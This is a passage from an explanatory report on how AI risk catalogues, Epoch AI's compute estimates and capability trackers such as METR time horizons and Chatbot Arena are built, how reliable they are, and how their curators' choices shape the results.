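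Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities of catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. One of those tournaments set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, so the lower figures aren't a direct contradiction. The study is still a better basis for ranking risks than the number of entries, as long as readers don't give much weight to a difference of 0.05 points.

### Mitigations and laws

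The team has built a similar catalogue of mitigations, or ways to reduce risks. The researchers started with 831 mitigations from 13 documents and could classify 98% of them, according to *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025). For the current version, they screened more than 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for suggestions. They extracted 2,206 mitigations from 47 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* page. Language models helped classify the mitigations, and people checked the results.

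Frequency can mislead too. A measure may appear in 30 documents because it is cheap or sounds reasonable, and the catalogue has no data on whether organisations use it or whether it works. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) criticises the first version for relying entirely on published proposals, and adds categories based on what organisations did after real incidents. This improves the evidence about use, but those responses may not have worked.

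The team has also mapped more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from AGORA, CSET's AI governance archive. A language-model pipeline gives scores from 1 to 3 for how fully each document covers the 24 risk subdomains and 14 economic sectors. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains that good coverage requires clear, specific references and at least several sentences of description.

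A high score shows that a document discusses a risk at length, not that the document controls the risk effectively. AGORA also includes proposed laws, so researchers need to filter by legislative status before counting legal protections. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), which announced the expanded mapping, gives no accuracy figures for the scores. Anyone using the scores to find gaps in the law should first read a sample of the low-scoring documents.

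*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, used GPT-5.2 to label passages from company documents with the same 24 subdomains. The model had to supply a quotation for every label, and people independently coded the material to check its labels.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a tool that displays risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. This makes it easy to spot a risk that has many incidents and few laws, but the contrast may come from how each collection was put together. The paper numbers cyberattacks and weapons as 4.2 and fraud as 4.3, but the Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page reverses the two numbers, so a researcher who combined data from both by number alone would mix up these categories.

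### Neutral entries, chosen categories

Because the curators take each source as written, they don't have to decide whether a warning is plausible, so they can't quietly drop ideas they find far-fetched, such as harm to sentient AI systems. Anyone who doubts an entry can look up the quotation and page number. Rewriting the entries to a common standard would make them easier to count, but readers would then have to trust the curators' interpretation of each source.

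The categories involve much more judgement. Slattery and colleagues chose Weidinger's and Yampolskiy's frameworks partly because other authors often cited them, which favours established ways of thinking. They acknowledge that a starting framework creates a particular "lens" and that the results may differ from what the original authors meant.

The choice of category can matter, as it does for autonomous weapons. In the second draft of the domain taxonomy, these weapons had their own subcategory under AI system capability and safety. The researchers later moved them to malicious use because they judged that most of the risk comes from deliberate human decisions. They accept that such a weapon could also malfunction and cause unintended harm. Critics of autonomous weapons could reasonably argue that this possibility is central to the danger.

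The researchers document these changes, so a user who disagrees with them can download the entries and regroup them. Regrouping can't make up for missing sources, though. The researchers exclude documents that aren't in English, so Chinese organisations appear only through material available in English, such as a risk management framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI.

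## Selecting models and estimating training compute

The MIT researchers can copy each risk from a published document and note the page number, but Epoch AI's staff have to estimate many of the figures in their database because many developers don't say how much computing they used to train a model. The staff also choose which models to record.

### Entry conditions and notable models

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* gives three conditions for entering the database:

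1. Reliable documentation must show that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning.
2. The model must include a component that learns.
3. Someone must actually have trained it, so a purely theoretical description isn't enough.

Epoch then marks a model as notable if it meets at least one of these criteria:

- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- Its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
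- It has more than a million monthly active users.
- It was the best existing model for a task of genuine interest, usually as shown by a recognised benchmark.
- It has an equivalent level of historical significance.
- Epoch's staff judge it to be at least as notable for some other reason, such as an unusually good trade-off between cost and performance.

The cost criterion gets harder to meet over time. Once the most expensive model has cost more than $100 million, the threshold is 1% of that model's cost. If a developer then spends $1 billion on one model, the threshold rises to $10 million, and a $5 million model that would once have qualified on cost no longer does.

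A benchmark counts as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, has at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or was published in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Epoch's staff can also accept other evidence. For example, they treated the weather model GraphCast as state of the art based on a comparison with other models on a weather database.

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, one of Epoch's own examples, meets the entry conditions because it describes a well-documented system that learned to play games. It is notable because it has more than 5,000 citations and the system advanced the state of the art.

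*Scaling scaling laws with board games* also involved trained models, but they were small, the paper isn't highly cited and its author wasn't trying to set a record. Epoch marks it "No" for inclusion in its table, even though it fails only the notability criteria. This may be out of date, because the documentation covered only notable models until July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The paper's models could now enter the full list without the "notable" label.

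Epoch AI's FAQ is also out of date, as it gives the citation threshold as 1,000 instead of 5,000. Researchers who want to reproduce the notable subset should use the label in the data rather than reapply the published criteria.

### Coverage and delays

The database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, but its coverage varies widely by period and field.

| Period | Language models | Vision models | Epoch's assessment |
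|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2018 | 1,801 | 536 | Most thorough, with a delay for the newest models |
| 2010–2018 | 131 | 152 | Fair |
| Before 2010 | 215 models in all fields | | Quite sparse |

Coverage of more specialised fields, such as audio generation, is probably worse. For the years before 2010, Epoch relied on textbooks and reviews instead of a systematic search. The rise from 131 to 1,801 language models therefore reflects both a growing field and better coverage.

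Epoch runs an automated Google search for new models each week, and its staff add others by hand. It aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Prominent models tend to use more training compute, so the average for recent months will probably look too high until Epoch adds the rest.

When a developer releases several versions of a model, Epoch prioritizes the one that used the most compute. This is reasonable for studying the largest training runs, but it makes the database a poor guide to the models people typically use.

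### Two ways to estimate compute

Epoch uses the developer's own compute figure if there is one. Otherwise, its staff prefer to count the operations that training required. If they lack the details for that count, they estimate compute from the hardware used. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains both methods.

The count starts with the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. The usual approximation is:

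training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. If the developer trains on the same text three times, its tokens count three times.

The hardware method uses a different set of facts:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

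Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Enough figures are public to use both methods on the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their larger model had 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps on batches of about 25,000 tokens, or about 7.5 billion tokens. Training took 3.5 days (302,400 seconds) on eight Nvidia P100 chips, and the researchers estimated each chip's speed at 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP a second.

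| Method | Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Epoch's layer-by-layer count | 3 × 310 million × 7.5 billion | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Hardware at 30% utilisation | 8 × 9.5 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 302,400 | 6.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Hardware at 50% utilisation | 8 × 9.5 × 10¹² × 0.5 × 302,400 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Hardware with no allowance for utilisation | 8 × 9.5 × 10¹² × 302,400 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

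The two methods agree if the chips ran at about 42% of the stated speed, which is within the normal range.

Epoch's layer-by-layer count is 27% lower than the simple formula's result, apparently because of an error. The model's "attention heads" relate the words in a sentence to one another. Epoch's calculation assumes each head takes 64 numbers as input, but in the published design each head receives all 1,024 numbers that represent a token. Correcting this raises Epoch's result to about 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

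The last row gives the figure that Vaswani and colleagues published, which is more than twice the estimate based on parameters and tokens. A developer's own figure isn't always the best one, so it helps to know how the developer calculated it.

### How confident Epoch is

Epoch gives each record one of three confidence labels. Since June 2024, each label has represented a 90% confidence interval, so about one true value in ten should fall outside the stated range. The last column shows the range each label implies for an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP.

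| Label | Stated accuracy | Range for an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

An estimate can still be "Confident" if Epoch's staff had to assume only the utilisation. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, may be less certain. Its developers reported using one chip for a week but did not report the number format. Chips can do more operations per second when each number takes up fewer bits, so the format could change the result by a factor of four. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 rests on second-hand reports of its hardware and training time, so Epoch treats it as "Speculative".

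Epoch's confidence label describes the least certain of three values: training compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model with a well-documented compute figure can therefore get a poor label if Epoch had to guess the size of its dataset. Researchers who discard all "Speculative" records will lose some good compute figures.

When little is known about either the model or its hardware, Epoch's staff can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. They fit curves to the scores of models with known training compute, then find how much compute would normally produce the scores of the model in question. Epoch warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

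This method also assumes that developers get similar results from the same compute. If one company's methods are four times as efficient as those of the models used to fit the curves, the estimate for its model will be about four times too high. Epoch tries to limit the error by comparing models of similar efficiency, but a company may keep its latest improvements secret.

### Where the formulas mislead

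Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the network. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The correct estimate of its training compute is 6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full trillion parameters would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 20 times too high. Developers of closed models often disclose neither the total parameter count nor the number used per token.

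During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards its better attempts. The developer may discard many of the answers the model generates, so the number of tokens the model learns from isn't enough to estimate the total compute.

A small amount of extra training can make a model much more capable. In a 2025 newsletter written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of hard science questions and o1-high scored 77%, although the extra training had probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's original training compute. Some of the gain came from letting o1-high spend longer on each question.

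According to the same newsletter, Epoch adds together the compute from initial training and from later stages such as reinforcement learning. However, the database's documentation lists a separate column for fine-tuning compute, and DataHub, which hosts a copy of the data, has a separate field for "post-training compute". Researchers who add these columns together without checking a record's notes may count some compute twice.

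Epoch leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, training material written by other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating this data took the equivalent of about 25% of the compute budget for initial training. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but it couldn't have existed without the larger model.

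The database has one record per model, not per training run, so failed runs and small experiments don't have separate entries. Some successful models are also missing because their developers haven't released them.

### Anthropic checks the estimates

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to test their compute estimates. Its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

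*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the limit includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The discrepancy therefore can't come from outsiders counting stages that Anthropic left out.

Anthropic had corrected an outside estimate before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a note from a writer whom the company had contacted to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wasn't a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

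The new disclosure doesn't show how far off Epoch's estimates were, because it gives only an upper limit for "most" models and refers to public estimates in general. Epoch had apparently not responded publicly by 5 December.

Epoch's wide ranges also make a single entry hard to disprove. Suppose a Claude model used just under 10²⁶ FLOP. A "Confident" estimate would have to exceed 3 × 10²⁶ for its range to exclude the true value, and a "Speculative" one would have to exceed 3.1 × 10²⁷. The disclosure is a better test of the estimates as a group. Random errors should make some estimates too low, so a set that is nearly always too high suggests a shared mistake.

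Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, worked out what might have gone wrong with his own estimate for Claude Opus 4 models. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. After the disclosure, he revised these guesses to about 450 billion and 60:

- before: 6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- after: 6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

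Cutting the parameter count by less than a third and halving the tokens per parameter reduced the compute estimate by a factor of four. Neither set of guesses is confirmed, and Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Company spending is also a poor guide to the training compute of a single model. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, runs at 40% utilisation and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Anthropic could spend most of the money on serving customers, running experiments and generating data without making any single training run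 larger.

Kaplan attributes the low totals to better algorithms, which he says have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run. If he is right, Epoch's "frontier" subset could leave out some of the most capable models, because it ranks models only by training compute.

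### How bad estimates distort trends

If every estimate of training compute is twice the true figure, the trend line is too high but the growth rate is still correct. The growth rate will be wrong if the errors grow over time, as they might when companies become more secretive.

Suppose a company's largest training run grows from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 to 8 × 10²⁵ in 2026, so its compute doubles each year. If outsiders estimate the first figure correctly but overestimate the second by a factor of four, at 3.2 × 10²⁶, their chart will show compute quadrupling each year. Adding more models won't correct this error if the new estimates rest on the same assumptions.

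Leaving out uncertain models can also bias the results. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), an earlier study of Epoch's data, began with 796 notable models and kept only the 276 that had compute estimates and were published between October 2015 and the end of 2023. If the companies with the largest training runs disclose the least, a similar filter could make growth look slower than it is.

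Errors in training compute estimates can affect which models appear in a chart as well as where they appear. Overestimating one model's compute can push another model out of the top ten, and so out of Epoch's frontier subset. A model with no compute estimate can't be ranked.

Counts of models above a fixed threshold can be too high or too low. Epoch AI has projected that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. It warns that the true number may be higher, because developers are less likely to document models well behind the frontier. Overestimates of compute like those Kaplan described would inflate the count by including models that never reached the threshold.

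Epoch includes the compute for a base model in the total for each model built on it, so adding up those totals counts the base model more than once, even if each total is accurate. This may apply to Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. 机器之心 reports that the three had almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic built them on the same base model.

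### What companies could disclose

The most useful disclosure would be the total compute for each model, divided into initial training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Companies would also need to identify models that share a base and explain whether they counted the operations or estimated them from hardware.

Companies have a reason to keep parameter and token counts private, because competitors could use them to work out how efficient their methods are. Disclosing a range for training compute would reveal less and still help. If Anthropic disclosed that a model had used between 3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest possible figure would be only about three times the lowest, compared with nearly 1,000 times for a "Speculative" estimate.

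Pretraining loss is useful for other purposes, but it can't replace a compute figure. OpenAI has released pretraining losses for 13 models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. More compute, better data and better algorithms could all have contributed. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

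Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute. This would show outsiders how much compute goes to developing models, but not how much went into each model. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, who might then be able to confirm compute totals without publishing the underlying details.

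Even figures released a year late would help Epoch. It could measure how far off its original estimates had been for each company and adjust its estimates for newer models accordingly.

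## Scoring and comparing model capabilities

Training compute is an uncertain guide to what a model can do, especially if Kaplan is right that better algorithms have driven most recent progress. Capability trackers test the models instead. Their curators choose which models to test and which tests to count, and both choices affect the ranking.

METR, the non-profit that estimates time horizons, can't test every release. On its live results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. After an update on 8 May 2026, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a result.

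The choice of tests affects how models compare, because developers seem to specialise. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) predicted each model's scores from its general ability. Anthropic's Claude models tended to beat the prediction on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models fell short and Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. A tracker would therefore favour Anthropic if it added more coding tests and Google if it added more image tests.

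Tests also become less useful as models improve. When two models both score 99%, the test can't show how far apart they are, a problem called saturation. Ho and colleagues note that this often happens within months of a benchmark's release. Scores can saturate below 100% because some benchmarks have errors in their answer keys. A test that is too hard has a similar problem, because a weak model and a very weak one will both score zero. Curators have to keep adding harder tests and then find a way to compare new scores with old ones.

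### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They give each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. An S-shaped curve links these to the model's score:

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model two units above it scores 88%. With a steeper slope, scores rise from low to high over a narrower range of capability.

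Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the hard one, which the curve gives for a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 3. Model B has been run only on the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, 3. The researchers can now predict that B would score 95% on the easy benchmark.

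The real calculation fits all the values at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these had too little overlap with the rest. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests and others from outside testers, who didn't always use the same scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work.

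The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch's published index uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### Dropping a saturated benchmark

Suppose two other models have scores on both benchmarks, and the easy benchmark is nearly saturated. The table compares each model's simple average score with the capability that best fits its scores, with the difficulties kept at 0 and 3.

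| | Easy test | Hard test | Average | Capability, both tests | Capability, hard test only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 97% | 40% | 68.5% | 2.63 | 2.59 |
| Model Y | 92% | 44% | 68.0% | 2.74 | 2.76 |

Model X leads Model Y by half a point on the average score. If the curator drops the easy test, Y moves four points ahead, though neither model has changed. In the fitted version, Y leads with or without the easy test, because the curve is so flat near the top that the test has little effect on the estimated capability of strong models.

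This is an advantage over a simple average, but saturated tests are still useful. Many older models have scores only on easy benchmarks, so without those benchmarks they couldn't be compared with new models.

On new benchmarks, most models score near zero, where the curve is also flat, so Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are probably too high. They also acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. Among benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation.

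### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues fitted a single straight line to the capabilities of frontier models, which rose by 0.55 units a year, or roughly 13 points on Epoch's published scale. Epoch AI later found that two lines fitted better. It selected the 17 models that had set a new record, out of 149 from December 2021 to December 2025, and looked for the date at which a change of slope best matched the data.

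Epoch's best estimate of when progress sped up is 8 April 2024. Record scores rose by about 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for that ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch also found a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in METR's time horizons, and dated it to October 2024.

Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model in the data, came out in September 2024, after the entire interval Epoch estimated for the start of the acceleration. If that interval is right, reasoning models can't have started the faster pace, though they may have sustained it. Epoch also didn't test a smooth exponential curve, which would look slow at first and fast later without any sudden change. The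 evidence that progress got faster is therefore stronger than the evidence for a sudden change in April.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's scale is easier to understand than Epoch's because its unit is human working time. METR pays skilled people with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has succeeded or METR has no reliable timing, its staff estimate the length.

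The people METR times have little background knowledge of each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

An AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

probability of success = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The slope, *β*, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, using natural logarithms. Its predicted chance of success is 80% on a 30-minute task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

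GPT-5 had an estimated 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied between tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, partly because models were bad at reading the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

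### How far the estimates moved

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original set of 170 tasks with one of 228. Its staff added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a task was confusing, had scoring errors or was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of those.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
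|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates were within the previous confidence intervals, but estimates for older models fell and those for recent models rose. As a result, the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR also switched to different testing software, which had a much smaller effect.

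Two months later, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the curves too shallow and raised recent models' horizons. The correction cut those horizons by up to 20%. The same analysis shows that the method can behave strangely when a model succeeds at most of the available tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but when METR's researcher changed all its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the horizon fell to nine hours. The failures on short tasks had been flattening the curve, so removing them made it steeper and moved the 50% point to a shorter task length.

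A few tasks can also greatly affect a model's measured horizon. Without the tasks that METR had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon was just over seven hours. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine. *How to game the METR plot* made a similar criticism of the 2025 results, when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours and the set contained only 14 tasks of that length.

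The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which the reanalysis couldn't rule out, the doubling time could change too.

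The same proportional increase in human time may not always add the same difficulty for AI, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and have the same height on a logarithmic chart.

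### Time horizons in late 2026

The new task set could reliably measure the strongest models for only a few months. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as nearly saturated. By April, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

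One response is to use the 80% horizon, which is shorter, so more tasks are close to it in length. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) put the 80% horizon at a bit over an hour for the best public models in April, when the 50% horizon had mostly stopped being informative. But the 80% figure is more sensitive to odd failures on short tasks, and it almost doubled in METR's test with the altered results.

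METR also responded by writing longer tasks. On 20 November, it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. About 40 hours is far above the old 16-hour limit, so the estimate depends on the new tasks and on how well METR knows how long they take people.

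The update also covers work that software can't easily mark. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a week therefore applies to tasks with clear criteria for success, and is weak evidence of how well models do work that depends on judgement.

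### Chatbot Arena and the Leaderboard Illusion

People can also compare models without an answer key. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023. The operators turn the votes into ratings like those of chess players, using this formula for the chance that model A beats model B:

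probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ʙ − *R*ᴀ)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them. There is no maximum score, because each comparison is between two models. But votes measure what visitors prefer, and visitors may prefer a confident, well-formatted answer to a correct one. Ho and colleagues also point out that their own method is much cheaper because it doesn't need a crowd of voters.

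In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that Chatbot Arena had favoured a few large developers. They analysed about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also asked anonymous models on the site who had made them, which helped reveal versions that developers were testing privately.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. A developer could test many versions and publish only the best result. If 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each rating by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning only about 53% of votes against the lower-rated model, but it could move a model up several places in a close ranking.

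The researchers also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. To test the value of this data, they trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests taken from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

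LMArena's operators replied that they had published their policy on private testing and that such testing was open to all developers. They argued that the highest-scoring of several versions may really be better than the others, just as a basketball league's top shooter isn't simply lucky. They also objected that a language model marks the answers on ArenaHard, so the 23.5% and 49.9% don't come from human votes. They disputed the researchers' figures for open models as well.

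The operators are right about ArenaHard, and choosing the best version is a normal part of developing a product. But the highest of 27 ratings usually reflects some luck as well as quality. New votes on the released model would remove the luck if the operators discarded the votes from private testing. An equal right to test also helps large companies more, because they can afford to build more versions. Some of the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the case for disclosing the number of private versions doesn't depend on their motives.

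The tested version of a model may also differ from the one people get, as happened with Llama 4. Meta publicised a second-place rating for an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the leaderboard's operators tested the version Meta had released, it ranked about 30 places lower.

### Comparing the three trackers

| | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR time horizon | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
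| Which models | Models with at least four benchmark scores | Notable models, as METR's capacity allows | Models that developers submit or operators add |
| Which tests | Dozens of existing benchmarks | METR's own set of tasks, most of them private | Whatever visitors ask |
| Who runs the tests | Epoch and outside testers | METR | The operators, with visitors as judges |
| Effort setting | Usually in the model's label | METR chooses the setup on a small set of practice tasks | Separate entries for some settings |
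| Uncertainty | Interval for each model except the two that fix the scale | Interval from resampling tasks and attempts | Interval from resampling votes |
| Unreleased models | Only if someone has published scores | Some private access; METR publishes once the model is public | Private tests of anonymous versions |

The effort setting controls how much a model can reason before it answers, so two results for the same model may not be comparable if their settings differ. Epoch's index lists GPT-5 at high effort, but Epoch's copy of METR's results labels it as medium. The labels for Claude Opus 4.5 show a reasoning allowance of 32,000 tokens in the index and 16,000 in METR's results. Anyone who combines the trackers should match the settings as well as the model names.

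The intervals also omit some sources of error. METR's doesn't account for errors in human times, and accounting for them widened it by 14% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Chatbot Arena's covers chance in the voting but not the effect of a developer choosing the version that happened to score highest. Even as they stand, the intervals are too wide to rank many models. In Epoch's data from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 (interval 152 to 158) and GPT-5.2 scored 152 (149 to 157).

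Access to unreleased models lets a tracker find out more, but the developer may limit what it can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR's staff extensive access to non-public information and kept the right to redact it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't check it.

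## Versions, corrections and the end of a database

When METR replaced its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, although GPT-5 was the same model as before. A number in any living database can change in three ways:

- New events: something happens and a curator records it.
- Corrected entries: a curator merges duplicates, fixes a mistake or fills in a missing detail.
- Changed rules: a curator adopts a new definition, threshold or classifier.

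A new database entry doesn't always mean that something new has happened. If AIID's editors come across a 2022 incident in 2026, the total for 2022 goes up.

### How a company's total can rise without a new incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) publishes backups of its data with instructions for restoring them, so a researcher can rebuild the database as it stood at the time of each backup. The live site keeps changing. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to leave a note when they change what an incident record covers, but notes about later developments are optional.

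Company totals depend on a shared list of the people, organisations and systems named in incidents. When two entries turn out to be the same company, an editor merges them by choosing one to keep and deleting the other. The software then updates every incident that used the deleted entry and redirects that entry's page. Editors can't undo a merge with their ordinary tools. If someone merges a parent company with its subsidiary by mistake, separating them may require recovering data from a backup.

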